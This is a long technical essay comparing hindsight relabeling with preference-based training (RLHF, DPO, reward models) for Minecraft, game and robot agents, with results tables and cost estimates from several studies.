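The fraction is the same ratio that guidance uses. If the relabeled policy replaces $\pi_{\text{old}}$, this is exactly guidance with $\lambda = 1$, although Eysenbach and colleagues derived it differently. On standard goal-reaching tasks, the repair improved the median result by only 3%. The improvement rose to 149% when they skewed the recorded actions and 62% when they skewed the goals. They suspect that existing benchmarks make imitation look better than it is because their data is evenly spread. Human play is seldom that even, which fits with STEVE-1's heavy dependence on guidance.

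Russo's later analysis is more reassuring. It shows that for a single goal, exact imitation of successes can never lower the success rate, though it may barely raise it. On this account, the gambling agent goes wrong because "earn exactly 1 point" is a poor proxy for "earn as much as possible on average". The guarantee doesn't cover several goals that share one pool of recordings, so it is compatible with what Eysenbach and colleagues found.

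### What a true description leaves out

Under the formula, an action that never appears in the recordings has a popularity of zero and stays at zero for any $\lambda$. Russo shows that imitating successes also acts like a limit on how much the policy can change, and that moving toward rare actions uses up especially much of that limit. For a fixed limit, the highest probability that a rare action can reach is proportional to the square root of its frequency $\delta$ in the recordings. Under the kind of penalty that RLHF uses, it is proportional to $1/\log(1/\delta)$. For an action that players take once in 10,000 times, the two expressions come to 1% and 11%.

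But the formula treats each situation and goal separately, while a neural network can apply what it learned from one to another. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a model that controls many kinds of robots and learns mostly by imitation. Its recordings showed robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave, but never the reverse. When told to move food from the microwave to the fridge, it did much better than its predecessors. It could also load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task the company describes as new to it, when a person talked it through the steps. The recordings therefore don't have to contain every task, as long as they contain the skills each task requires.

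A true description can also leave out how well a player did a task, so the agent learns clumsy ways to chop a tree along with efficient ones. The agent's speed depends partly on how the labeling program picks goals. In the version that Eysenbach and colleagues analyze, moments further ahead are less likely to be chosen as goals. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a goal 60 steps away is 3.3 times as likely to be chosen as one 180 steps away, which favors quick routes. STEVE-1 picks goals by jumping ahead at random, which only excludes routes longer than ten seconds.

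Hindsight labels also don't teach an agent when to stop. In STEVE-1's training data, the label changes as soon as the player reaches the goal, so the policy never trains on a goal that has been reached but still applies. It faces this situation when a user asks for one block of dirt and it has just picked one up. Lifshitz and colleagues also edited the contractors' recordings to cut moments with no player input, as OpenAI had done for VPT, which removed many examples of players standing still. Their tests wouldn't reveal the problem, because an agent that never stops digging gets a higher dirt score.

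In *SIMA 2*, Bolton and colleagues added idle steps, in which the agent presses nothing, to the bridge data so that the agent would stay still after finishing a task. They also tested whether it did. When an on-screen message signals success, many tests require the message to remain for several seconds, so an agent that moves on too soon may fail. Some tests limit how many actions the agent may take after completing the task, and others give it a series of instructions, each arriving when the previous one is done. Adding idle steps takes little work and fits easily into imitation, because no one has to compare two attempts and standing still looks much the same after any task. Some of their reinforcement learning tasks also gave the agent extra rewards for being easy to control.

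Actions that an agent should never take are harder to handle. Suppose one stretch of play in 1,000 shows someone burning down another player's house. An agent that only clones the recordings will do this about as rarely. But if a labeler truthfully labels those stretches "burn down the house", a user can request arson just as they can request any other labeled goal. Because the goal is so rare, requesting it can make an action up to 1,000 times as common, compared with 1.85 times at the ravine.

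One answer is to leave harmful play out of the training data. Abi Raad and colleagues avoided games with harmful content, such as extreme violence, when they chose SIMA's training games. This is a sensible precaution, but it screens whole games, and what counts as harm depends on the game. They included Goat Simulator 3, where most quests involve wreaking havoc. Screening games also doesn't exclude a recording from a peaceful game in which a player tears down a neighbor's hut for the timber. "Collect wood" is a true label for that recording, and an agent that imitates it may tear down the hut when someone asks for wood.

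A more careful labeler could write "collect wood without damaging the hut" whenever that was true. With exact learning, an agent given this instruction would leave the hut alone. But if only 2% of players take wood from the hut, the longer label barely helps to predict what the others do. It lowers the loss for that decision by $-\log 0.98$, or about 0.02, so training does little to make the agent use the extra words. The labeler would also have to mention the hut, the fence, the crops and everything else that players normally leave alone, whereas a ban should apply even when the instruction doesn't mention it.

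Deleting the offending stretches is simpler, and it works if a person or program can find them. But finding them requires judging which behavior is acceptable as well as describing it.

### Labels that contain judgments

A defender of relabeling can reply that labels can also describe how well a player did. If the labeler writes "a quick, tidy build" for some recordings and "a slow, messy build" for others, a user can ask for a quick, tidy build. By Bayes' rule, that request raises the probability of actions that led to such builds, and the bad recordings become useful as contrast.

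The added words have to be chosen with care. At the ravine, every quick crossing is a jump. An agent that learns from the true label "cross the ravine quickly" will always jump when given that instruction and will fall half the time, which is worse than the players, who sometimes take the bridge. Russo shows the same effect with 100 options, one of which reliably scores about 0.9 while the others average 0.5 but vary widely. An agent that counts only fairly high scores as successes does better than one that gives every score its due weight. If the threshold is too high, though, the agent starts choosing options that occasionally score very high, and its average falls.

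Ai and colleagues have tested judgments in labels on a large scale. Besides the task, each training example can include three facts about how the robot performed:

- its speed, measured by the length of the episode and rounded to the nearest 500 steps
- its quality, on a scale from 1 to 5
- whether it made a mistake in the current segment, such as failing to grasp an object

When the robot is in use, the instruction always specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and a time that only the fastest 15% of recorded episodes achieved. Ai and colleagues also apply guidance to these labels, at moderate strengths of 1.3 to 2.2. The resulting model performed about as well as earlier models specialized for single tasks through reinforcement learning, such as making espresso, and it folded laundry and assembled boxes faster than they did. A version trained without the three labels did worse on every task in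 that comparison, especially in how much it got done per hour.

The reply is right that labels can carry judgments and that imitation can make good use of them. But of the three labels, only speed can be measured automatically. People watched the recordings to score their quality and mark the mistakes, which is the human evaluation that relabeling was supposed to avoid. The scores also contain the information in preference data, because they show which of two recordings is better whenever their scores differ.

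In some cases a program can score quality. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (2026) computes quality from the recorded positions and contacts of objects, which show how far a robot had progressed. With labels for whole episodes, three robot models succeeded more often on average than with plain behavioral cloning. Whole-episode labels also worked better on average than labels for short chunks of action, though this depended on the model. A game could similarly record damage taken or materials wasted. A build's tidiness is harder to judge from such records, and using a VLM to judge it would bring back the risk of false labels.

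An earlier Physical Intelligence model relies even more on evaluation. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, first label each attempt by its outcome. They use these results to train a *value function*, a network that looks at the current situation and estimates how close the robot is to success. The *advantage* of an action is how much better things went over the next $N$ steps than the value function expected:

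$$A(o_t, a_t) = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t),$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step and $V$ the estimate. Each action then gets a label that says whether its advantage was high, the policy learns by imitation with this label as an extra input, and in use the robot always receives the label for good actions.

This would solve the ravine problem. Let $V$ be the chance of getting across. It is 54% before the decision, 90% for a player who has set off for the bridge, and 50% for a player in mid-air. If we compare $V$ before and right after the decision, the bridge is better than expected and every jump is slightly worse, including the jumps that succeed. An agent instructed to take better-than-expected actions therefore always takes the bridge. If we compared $V$ only after the player had landed, successful jumps would again be labeled better than expected, and the labels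 would again depend on luck.

On some of their hardest tasks, Amin and colleagues more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. They still trained the policy by imitation, but they needed judged outcomes and a second network, the value function, to spread those judgments over individual actions. This network fills much of the role of a reward model in RLHF.

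Even when every label is true, asking for quality 5 only produces behavior like the best in the recordings. Some of the best recordings for the newer model came from robots running its predecessor, which was trained with reinforcement learning. When Ai and colleagues left out all the recordings that robots had made on their own, including these, performance fell on every task in the comparison. So some of the behavior that users could request with quality labels came from reinforcement learning.

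## How much does preference data add?

Physical Intelligence's quality labels added human judgment to training, but its robots still learned by imitation. Other researchers have trained agents on judgments of the agents' own behavior, and three of these experiments started with agents already trained by behavioral cloning. One used STEVE-1 and GROOT, so it comes closest to measuring what relabeling fails to teach. The agents in the other two never learned from hindsight labels.

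### A better goal for the same policy

STEVE-1 and GROOT take goals as embeddings, which here are lists of 512 numbers. In *Preference Goal Tuning*, Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024) froze both policies and adjusted only those numbers to find the goal that produces the best behavior. That goal could be any list of 512 numbers, including one that matches no sentence or clip.

The search starts from an ordinary prompt. The agent attempts the task a few hundred times, and a program ranks the attempts by the reward that the game environment returns. The 180 best attempts count as preferred and the 180 worst as rejected. Training then uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method from language models that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. It minimizes

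$$\mathcal{L}(g) = -\sum_{(\tau_w,\,\tau_l)} \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r_g(\tau_w) - r_g(\tau_l)\,]\big), \qquad r_g(\tau) = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, g)}{\pi(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, g_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $g$ is the new goal, $g_{\text{ref}}$ the original one, and $\beta = 0.6$ sets the strength of the preferences.

This is the loss for RLHF's reward model with a different score. The score $r_g(\tau)$ is positive if the new goal makes a trajectory's actions more likely than the original goal did. At the start the two goals are identical, so every trajectory scores 0 and each pair adds 0.69 to the loss. If a new goal raises the good attempt's score to 2 and lowers the bad one's to −1, the loss falls to 0.15. The agent can then make fresh attempts with the new goal for another round of tuning. Performance kept rising for up to three rounds.

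Zhao and colleagues tested 17 Minecraft tasks, with up to 200 steps (ten seconds) per attempt. They report average relative gains of 81.6% for STEVE-1 and 72.0% for GROOT. These figures sound more impressive than they are, because a relative gain can be enormous when the agent hardly ever succeeded to begin with. GROOT's largest gain, 517%, came on a task where its success rate rose from 1.2% to 7.4%. The median task improved by about a third:

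| | STEVE-1 | GROOT |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar settings** | | |
| Average relative gain | 81.6% | 72.0% |
| Median relative gain | 30% | 34% |
| Average success rate on 14 tasks | 20% → 26% | 27% → 37% |
| **Changed settings** | | |
| Average relative gain | 36.9% | 73.8% |
| Median relative gain | 33% | 21% |
| Average success rate on 14 tasks | 22% → 29% | 25% → 32% |

(The other three tasks have no success rate, only a total reward.)

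The changed settings put the agent in a new place, sometimes with a different landscape or tool. In one hunting task, it got a diamond axe instead of an iron sword. None of the preference data came from these settings. STEVE-1's average gain was less than half as large as in the original settings, but its median gain hardly changed, so the drop comes from a few extreme tasks. GROOT's average gain held steady, but its median gain fell.

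Tuning the goal left the policies unchanged, so the gains must come from skills they already had. Zhao and colleagues also retrained GROOT's whole network, about 86 million parameters, on the same kind of comparisons. In familiar settings, this worked about as well as tuning the goal, but in changed settings it did worse on all six tasks they compared.

A list of near-synonyms had nearly tripled STEVE-1's dirt collection, so Zhao and colleagues tested whether tuning does more than fix a badly worded prompt. They started from five prompts for collecting wood, some of which already worked well, and every tuned goal did better than the best prompt a person had chosen. Relabeling seems to have taught these policies more than an ordinary prompt can bring out. But finding the better goal takes hundreds of ranked attempts, and a goal tuned for collecting wood doesn't help with hunting.

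Modest gains on single steps can add up over a longer task. When a separate planner directed GROOT through the steps of crafting wooden items from scratch, tuned goals raised its success on the hardest of five items from 37.8% to 64.9%.

STEVE-1 failed every attempt at two tasks, both before and after tuning. The method needs at least a few good attempts to prefer, so it can't help with a task the policy can't do at all.

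### Good attempts alone

DPO learns from bad attempts as well as good ones. To see whether it needs the bad ones, Zhao and colleagues also tuned GROOT's goal by plain behavioral cloning on the good attempts:

| Task | Before tuning | Imitating good attempts | Comparing good and bad attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting obsidian (success rate) | 42.0% | 18.2% | 57.2% |
| Using a tool on a pumpkin (success rate) | 48.3% | 45.4% | 57.8% |
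| One task scored by total reward | 3.14 | 3.28 | 3.62 |
| Another task scored by total reward | 4.91 | 4.76 | 6.58 |

Imitation helped slightly on one task and hurt on three. Retraining the whole network produced similar results. The success rate for obsidian fell to 15.0% with imitation and rose to 62.2% with DPO.

Good and bad attempts usually share most of their actions. To mine obsidian, for example, the agent has to keep hitting the same block for a long time. It may find the block and start hitting it in both attempts, but wander off too soon in the bad one. Imitation makes every action in the good attempt more likely, including those that also appear in the bad one. In the DPO loss, a change that raises both attempts' scores equally cancels out, so training concentrates on where the attempts differ.

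This explains why imitation adds little, but not why it cut the success rate for obsidian by more than half. According to Russo's analysis, exact imitation of successes can't make an agent worse at a single goal. The drop therefore probably came from how the network learned from a small set of attempts.

Hindsight relabeling also trains the agent to imitate only behavior that fits the instruction, though it uses far more recordings. Guidance adds a contrast between how the agent plays with and without the goal.

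The preferences for all 17 tasks came from the game's rewards. Zhao and colleagues left out tasks without a usable reward, such as building, where taste matters more. For one extra task, climbing a hill step by step, people labeled 40 attempts as good and 40 as bad. Tuning raised GROOT's score on TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo, from 24.8 to 26.0. Each score has an uncertainty of about 0.9, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge they can't be confident in the ranking. The study is good evidence that an agent benefits from comparing success with failure, but it provides almost no evidence about human taste.

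### Marks of progress in a simulated house

DeepMind collected human judgments on a far larger scale for *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022). The agent operated in a simulated house with toys and furniture. It had already learned by behavioral cloning from setter-solver data.

Five-minute episodes with different rooms and requests are much harder for people to compare than short clips that start from the same point. Abramson and colleagues therefore had raters watch one episode at a time and mark the moments when the agent got closer to completing the instruction or further from it. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck would earn a positive mark, and wandering into the wrong room would earn a negative one. Raters made 5.1 million marks in 364,690 episodes,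 or about 14 per episode.

The reward model treats each mark as a comparison between two moments of the same episode. It is a network that assigns a score $U_t$ to everything that has happened up to time $t$. For two moments $t_1 < t_2$, the loss depends on the marks between them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(U_{t_2} - U_{t_1}) & \text{if all marks are positive,} \\ -\log \sigma(U_{t_1} - U_{t_2}) & \text{if all marks are negative,} \\ C\,(U_{t_2} - U_{t_1})^2 & \text{if there are no marks,} \end{cases}$$

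where $C$ is a constant weight. Training skips pairs with both kinds of mark in between. The score should therefore rise when the agent picks up the duck, fall when it drops the duck, and stay level while nothing important happens. Abramson and colleagues call this an *inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model*, because it applies the usual formula for comparing two trajectories to two points in time.

The agent's reward at each step is the change in the score, $r_t = U_{t+1} - U_t$. An agent that repeatedly picks up and drops the duck gains little, because the penalties for dropping it cancel most of the rewards.

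The reward model also learned from negative examples that no rater had to mark. For about a third of the episodes, a program swapped in an instruction or a reply from another episode and treated the result as an example of bad behavior. Swapping in an instruction is the reverse of hindsight relabeling, because it pairs the behavior with an instruction that the behavior almost certainly doesn't fulfill.

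For reinforcement learning, the system rebuilt the rooms from recorded episodes and replayed the human setter's actions while the agent acted freely. The replayed setter couldn't respond to the agent, so this practice teaches little about conversation. The agent also kept imitating recordings of people.

On a scripted test with instructions of the form "Put X next to Y", the agent's success rate leveled off after about 700,000 updates of behavioral cloning on a fixed dataset. Reinforcement learning with the reward model then roughly doubled that rate. The resulting agent also beat an imitation-only agent with more than twice as many parameters.

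People then gave both kinds of agent live instructions and questions. They judged the agent with reinforcement learning successful 89% of the time, which is 92% or 93% of the rate for human solvers (the paper gives both figures). The imitation-only agent did significantly worse and took longer. The improvement was larger for moving and handling objects than for answering questions.

Abramson and colleagues also repeated the whole process for one task, building towers. They collected 55,000 episodes with the original agent, trained a new agent on people's marks, and collected 66,000 more episodes with the new agent for a second round. After the second round, the agent scored higher than people did on the same test, which an agent that only imitates people has no obvious way to do.

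Raters mostly judge what they have just seen, so an agent trained on their marks may learn to avoid any step that usually counts as a setback, even when the task requires it. For example, it might not take apart a crooked tower that it needs to rebuild.

#### Why exact rewards did worse with people

In the same study, Abramson and colleagues trained agents on exact rewards from a program that could check six kinds of task, such as lifting an object, placing it next to another, or counting. These agents did well on the six tasks but poorly when people gave the instructions.

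The difference between the instructions probably explains much of this. The program generated its requests from fixed templates, while people asked for things like "Bring me 2 water swimming objects" or told the agent to form a triangle out of books. Even a perfectly accurate reward for six kinds of request doesn't train the agent to handle other kinds.

However, the comparison doesn't show that human judgments are better than a program's judgments of the same behavior. The agent with the learned reward model practiced on a wide range of recorded human requests, while the other agents practiced on templates. Both the reward source and the variety of instructions differed, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

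No one trained a relabeled agent in this house either. The imitation-only agent had an advantage over a relabeled agent because it learned from live instructions, so its shortfall wasn't due to descriptions that missed a player's intent. It still had a lot of room for improvement, and an agent trained on later descriptions would probably have had at least as much to gain.

### One jump pad out of three

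In the Bleeding Edge experiment, Jelley and colleagues wanted an agent that always took one particular jump pad out of three. After the 300 clean runs, it still split its visits roughly evenly among them.

Jelley and colleagues let this agent play and had a program rank 1,000 of its runs. Runs that reached the desired pad came first, then runs that reached another pad, then failures, with faster runs ranked higher within each group. Pairing every run with every other gives nearly 500,000 comparisons. They call the method "Synthetic RLHF" on the project page *Aligning Agents like LLMs*.

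Few of those comparisons were necessary. After about 100 comparisons, a reward model built on the agent's own network matched the ranking on more than 90% of new pairs. Making that many comparisons would take a person less than an hour. Reinforcement learning then adjusted only the last part of the agent's network over 9,600 episodes.

Jelley and colleagues also tried an extra stage before this practice, which they call *preference fine-tuning*. The reward model picks the best fifth of the 1,000 runs, and the agent imitates them. The results at each stage were:

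| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all recordings | Some pad in 56% of runs |
| + 300 clean runs | Some pad in 89%, about 30% for each |
| + reinforcement learning | Left pad consistently, right pad about 40% |
| + preference fine-tuning instead | Partial improvement for both pads |
| + preference fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Desired pad in nearly 100%, left or right |

The agent almost never reached the right pad when it started on the right-hand side of the island, even though the two pads should have been equally hard to learn. Only 1% of its successful runs to that pad started on that side. Each run starts at one of four points, two on each side, so in half of all episodes the agent hardly ever did what the reward model was supposed to reward, and reinforcement learning had almost nothing to reinforce.

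The clean runs had caused some of this trouble by making the agent more reliable but less varied. When Jelley and colleagues skipped training on those runs, they could steer the agent to either pad about equally well, although it learned more slowly and ended up less reliable. They point out in an earlier version of the study that each stage of training makes the agent more specialized and can make its policy more brittle.

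The lopsided runs could also mislead a reward model. Jelley and colleagues built a second type of reward model on random features of the image instead of the agent's network. For the right pad, more comparisons made this model worse, until it agreed with the true ranking only about 20% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They suspect it had learned to prefer short runs from one starting point, where 84% of the successful runs to that pad began. Preference data can therefore mislead a model even when every comparison is correct, much as true labels can.

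### Would a label have been enough?

Hindsight labels could have expressed everything in this experiment's preference data. The program that ranked the runs had access to which pad the agent had reached and how long it took, and a program could write the same information as a label. The recordings of human matches include the state of the game, so it could label the start of each match in all 9,875 hours "take the left pad", "take the middle pad" or "take the right pad". A single policy could then learn to follow all three instructions, with no retraining for each pad.

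Such a label would probably influence the agent strongly. If a player is equally likely to choose any of three pads, knowing the choice lowers the loss for that decision by $\log 3$, or about 1.1. The instruction to spare the neighbor's hut lowered the loss by only 0.02. The human recordings probably also include more players who started on the right and took the right pad, which the agent had almost stopped doing after the clean runs.

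The label specifies where the agent should go, but not how to recover from errors on the way. The 300 clean runs all went straight to a pad, yet the agent that imitated them reached no pad in 11% of its runs. Jelley and colleagues attribute these failures to small errors that lead the agent into unfamiliar situations, as in Trackmania. During reinforcement learning, the agent encounters these situations and learns which actions get it out of them. If a label controlled the choice of pad perfectly and changed nothing else, the agent would reach the requested pad about 89% of the time, compared with nearly 100% after reinforcement learning.

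Preference data deserves less credit here than it might seem to. The comparisons identified the desired pad, but a label could also have done that. The last ten points or so came from practice, which needs some kind of reward, though for this task the program that ranked the runs could have supplied it directly.

Preference fine-tuning is the closest thing to a test of the label, because it also imitates runs that reached the desired pad. It moved the agent only part of the way towards the desired behavior. But it gives a pessimistic estimate of what relabeling could do, since it used just 200 of the agent's own runs, and nearly all the successful runs to the right pad came from one side of the island. Labeling the human recordings would provide many more examples.

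Some behaviors, such as moving cautiously or being a fun opponent, are harder to specify. A designer may recognize them without being able to write a program or a sentence that identifies them. Human comparisons would be more useful for these behaviors, but the jump-pad task doesn't test this.

### Relabeling's share of the gain

Suppose an agent scores $b$ on a task before relabeling, $h$ after it, and $p$ after preference training on top of that. Relabeling's share of the total gain is

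$$\text{share} = \frac{h - b}{p - b}.$$

A share of 1 means that preference training added nothing, and a share of 0 means that relabeling did nothing. The formula makes sense only if all three scores come from the same task under the same conditions.

None of the three experiments provides all three scores. The agents in the simulated house and in Bleeding Edge were never trained with relabeling, so those experiments have no $h$. Zhao and colleagues give $h$ and $p$ for STEVE-1 and GROOT, but they didn't test a policy from before relabeling. Lifshitz and colleagues did test one, VPT, but their scores can't fill the gap because they used 2.5-minute runs and mostly counted the items it collected, while Zhao and colleagues used ten-second runs.

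Even so, $h$ and $p$ alone put a ceiling on the share. As long as preference training helps, a higher $b$ means a lower share, so the share is largest when $b = 0$, where it equals $h/p$. For GROOT, this gives the following limits:

| Task | $h$ | $p$ | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a tool on a pumpkin | 48.3% | 57.8% | 84% |
| Collecting obsidian | 42.0% | 57.2% | 73% |
| Crafting a crafting table | 5.4% | 14.6% | 37% |

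The true share could be much lower. Relabeling's share would be 59% if the same network without goals had collected obsidian in 20% of runs, and 32% if it had done so in 35%. Averaged over the 14 tasks with success rates, relabeling's share is at most about three quarters for both STEVE-1 and GROOT, so preference tuning accounts for at least roughly a quarter of the combined gain.

The result also depends on how well the preference training works. Using the same comparisons, Zhao and colleagues tried LoRA, which trains a small set of extra parameters instead of the goal. LoRA raised GROOT's success with obsidian to 71.2%, which lowers the limit for relabeling from 73% to 59%.

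A related share can be computed exactly from three GROOT scores on the same test: $b$ before tuning, $h$ after imitating its own good attempts, and $p$ after comparing good and bad attempts. Imitation's share of the gain from comparisons, $(h-b)/(p-b)$, was 29% on one of the two tasks scored by total reward and −9% on the other. It was −31% for the pumpkin task and −157% for obsidian. These numbers are for a further round of imitation after relabeling, not relabeling itself. They suggest that once a relabeled agent can do a task, imitating its own successes is a poor substitute for comparisons.

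The formula also favors whichever method comes first, so relabeling gets credit for every improvement it makes before preference training starts, even those preference training could have made by itself. In Bleeding Edge, an agent without labels reached the desired pad nearly every time. Relabeling could hardly have raised that score. It could have produced one agent that takes any of the three pads on request, but a score for a single task doesn't measure that.

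A direct comparison would avoid some of these problems. One agent would learn from hindsight labels and another from human preferences, and both would start from the same policy and take the same tests. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind in a game. One reason may be that researchers have mostly used language relabeling to enlarge existing datasets, as Xu and colleagues observe, so they had little reason to compare it with RLHF.

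The closest comparison involves language models. In *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023), a model tries to solve reasoning problems under the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem". If the answer is wrong, a program changes the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem", which turns the failure into a valid training example. The experiments include a reinforcement learning baseline that uses the final answers. But a program provided the feedback on these problems by checking the model's answers against the correct ones, so this isn't a comparison with human preferences either.

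## Is relabeling cheaper once everything is counted?

Relabeling looks cheapest when someone else has already paid for the recordings and the models. Training STEVE-1 cost $60, but OpenAI had spent far more on the model it started from. Preference methods start from similar models, so these inherited costs mostly cancel out when the two are compared. The remaining costs are for labels and for running the game, and relabeling's clearest saving is in running the game.

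### What the $60 leaves out

Lifshitz and colleagues based the $60 on renting an eight-GPU machine for 12 hours at Amazon's May 2023 rates for spare capacity. The figure seems to cover one training run, but not the experiments on starting weights and jump lengths. It also leaves out the few hours of labeling and the about 210 hours of Minecraft that VPT agents played to generate extra data.

The training cost also leaves out two larger expenses, the recordings and VPT itself. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) report in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* that OpenAI paid its contractors $20 an hour. STEVE-1 learned from about 540 hours of their play, which would cost about $10,800 at that rate, or 180 times as much as the training run. OpenAI had released the recordings, so Lifshitz and colleagues didn't have to pay for them.

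VPT's published results used about 4,500 hours of contractor play, which cost around $90,000. Contractor pay for the whole project came to about $160,000, because bugs spoiled some recordings and others were made for ideas that OpenAI dropped. The network that infers a player's actions from video was trained on about 2,000 hours of play, which cost $40,000, but training it on more than 100 hours hardly improved the agents that learned from its output. Baker and colleagues therefore estimate that $2,000 of recordings would have been enough for most of their results. Paying people to play all 70,000 hours that VPT imitated would have cost $1.4 million.

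The largest version of VPT trained for nine days on 720 GPUs, or about 156,000 GPU-hours. STEVE-1 started from a version with half as many parameters, trained on half as many passes through the videos, so training that version probably took about a quarter as many GPU-hours. STEVE-1's own training took 96 GPU-hours, though on a different type of GPU. If STEVE-1 started from the reward-trained weights, its total compute also includes six days of reinforcement learning on 80 GPUs and 56,719 CPUs.

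A studio with a new game would have neither VPT nor MineCLIP. GROOT is a better guide to the studio's costs, because it learned from 2,000 hours of contractor play without either model. That much play costs $40,000 at OpenAI's rate. But a studio that can record its customers' matches, as was done for 9,875 hours of Bleeding Edge, gets the play almost for free.

### Labels and game time

The table lists STEVE-1 and SIMA alongside the three preference experiments. Google DeepMind paid people to play and annotate for SIMA, but the total it paid doesn't seem to be public.

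| | Human labeling | Compute | Live game time | Inherited models or data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEVE-1 | A few hours for 2,000 clips | $60 | About 210 hours, played by VPT agents | VPT (70,000 hours of video), MineCLIP, 540 hours of contractor play |
| SIMA | Paid players and annotators, no public total | No public total | None in training | Two pretrained models, for images with text and for video |
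| DeepMind's simulated house | 5.1 million marks | Reinforcement learning for a 71-million-parameter agent | 30,000 hours of marked episodes, plus practice | Agent trained on setter-solver data |
| Bleeding Edge | About 100 comparisons, under an hour (estimate) | Reinforcement learning for the last layer of a 103-million-parameter network | About a day for one jump pad | 9,875 hours of recorded matches |
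| Preference Goal Tuning | Roughly 100 attempts or more per task, ranked by a program | Tuning of 512 numbers | Up to about an hour per task and round | STEVE-1 or GROOT, with all they inherited |

Labeling was a large expense only in the simulated house. Watching every episode that raters marked for *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* once at normal speed would take about 30,000 hours and cost $600,000 at OpenAI's rate. The actual time could be lower because raters could skip through the recordings, or higher because some episodes had several raters. Each episode also needed at least one person to give the instructions, which adds another 30,000 hours.

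In Bleeding Edge, by contrast, labeling took far less time than the agent's practice. Watching 100 pairs of ten-second runs takes about half an hour, which fits Jelley and colleagues' estimate of less than an hour of labeling. The agent then practiced for 9,600 episodes, or about a day of real-time play. It had also played 2,400 runs to provide training and test data for the reward model.

Zhao and colleagues give the number of attempts in Preference Goal Tuning only as an order of magnitude, around 100 per task. Their main setup used 180 good and 180 bad attempts of ten seconds each, or an hour of play per round.

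OpenAI's reinforcement learning for VPT is the extreme case. It used no human labels, but the agent played 1.4 million ten-minute games, or about 27 years of Minecraft. Most of the 56,719 CPUs ran the game, at roughly 35 CPUs for every game running at normal speed. The agent was trained to obtain a diamond pickaxe and made one in 2.5% of episodes.

Reinforcement learning can also require work on the game itself. Schmid and Frosio point out that collecting rewards normally takes access to the game engine, and that the alternatives, such as reading the game's memory or rebuilding the game, are complex. A reward model that scores video avoids this problem, but the agent still has to play the game during training. An agent that learns from relabeled recordings needs the game only for testing, unless its developers want to collect extra data, as STEVE-1's did.

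Hindsight labels also stay useful longer than comparisons of an agent's own attempts, which become less useful as the agent changes. The label "chop a tree" remains true of a recording whichever policy trains on it.

### Is describing behavior easier?

*Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire, 2024) argues that describing behavior is easier than demonstrating it. A teacher demonstrating a task for a robot has to understand the robot's controls and may need special equipment such as motion capture. Someone without that expertise can still watch the robot and describe what it did. A description also gives the agent more information than a reward does. If a teacher chooses among 1,000 equally likely instructions, the choice carries about 10 bits of information, while a choice between two clips carries at most one.

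The point about demonstrations is weaker for games, where millions of people already know the controls. RLHF doesn't need demonstrations either, so the relevant comparison is between describing behavior and judging it, and judging is also quick. At $20 an hour, STEVE-1's written labels would cost about 4 cents each, if "a few hours" means four. The comparisons in Christiano and colleagues' experiments took three to five seconds each, which would cost about 2 cents. A live instruction in DeepMind's virtual playroom would cost around 60 cents, because it occupied two people, a setter and a solver, for 54 seconds. Relabeling is therefore much cheaper per label than setter-solver data, but not cheaper than preference data.

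Misra and colleagues also prove how fast an agent can learn from descriptions. In each round $t$, the agent receives a situation $s_t$ and an instruction $x_t$, and responds with some behavior $y_t$. A teacher then describes what the agent did with an instruction $x'_t$. The agent never sees a correct response or a reward. Its hidden score is $P(x_t \mid y_t, s_t)$, the probability that the teacher would describe its behavior with the instruction it was given. The *regret* after $T$ rounds is how far the agent's total score falls short of the best possible one:

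$$\text{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_{y} P(x_t \mid y, s_t) - P(x_t \mid y_t, s_t)\Big).$$

The first result is that, with $K$ possible behaviors that have nothing in common, every learning method has expected regret at least proportional to $\sqrt{KT}$ in some world. In the proof, the teacher labels one special behavior "A" slightly more often than the others, which it labels "A" or "B" at random. An agent told to do "A" can find the right behavior only by trying many of them. In a game, the number of behaviors grows very quickly, since thirty yes-or-no choices in a row allow about a billion.

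The second result assumes that behaviors share features:

$$P(x \mid y, s) = f(x)^\top g(y, s),$$

where $g$ turns a behavior into a list of $d$ numbers and $f$ does the same for an instruction. The agent knows $g$ and has to learn $f$. An algorithm called LORIL estimates $f$ from the descriptions so far. It then picks the behavior with the highest estimated score plus a bonus, which is larger for behaviors unlike those it has tried. If the true $f$ is among the functions the algorithm considers, its regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ and depends on $d$, not on the number of behaviors. The average shortfall per round then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many descriptions. LORIL also beat the baselines in an experiment with images and natural language, where the assumption about shared features didn't hold.

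This guarantee requires the agent to have $g$ from the start, which is the kind of item the $60 leaves out. Misra and colleagues suggest taking $g$ from a pretrained model, much as STEVE-1 takes its embeddings from MineCLIP. Their agent also learns from descriptions of its own new attempts, so someone has to run the game. Because the hidden score measures only whether a description fits, an agent could reach zero regret and still do every task clumsily. The theorem gives good reason to think that descriptions can efficiently teach an agent to follow instructions, but it doesn't compare them with preference data.

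### Letting a model judge

A model can also supply preferences, which weakens the argument that RLHF needs expensive human judgments. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes a system that searches for a good reward function for agents in a racing game. In each iteration, a VLM compares runs by five agents, which gives ten possible pairs. It tended to choose the agents that human experts also favored, and the paper calls its preferences an effective replacement for human expertise. However, the VLM received other data about the runs along with the video. Its accuracy dropped significantly when it had only the video, which was all the human experts had. A studio that wants a reliable AI judge may therefore have to export data from its game.

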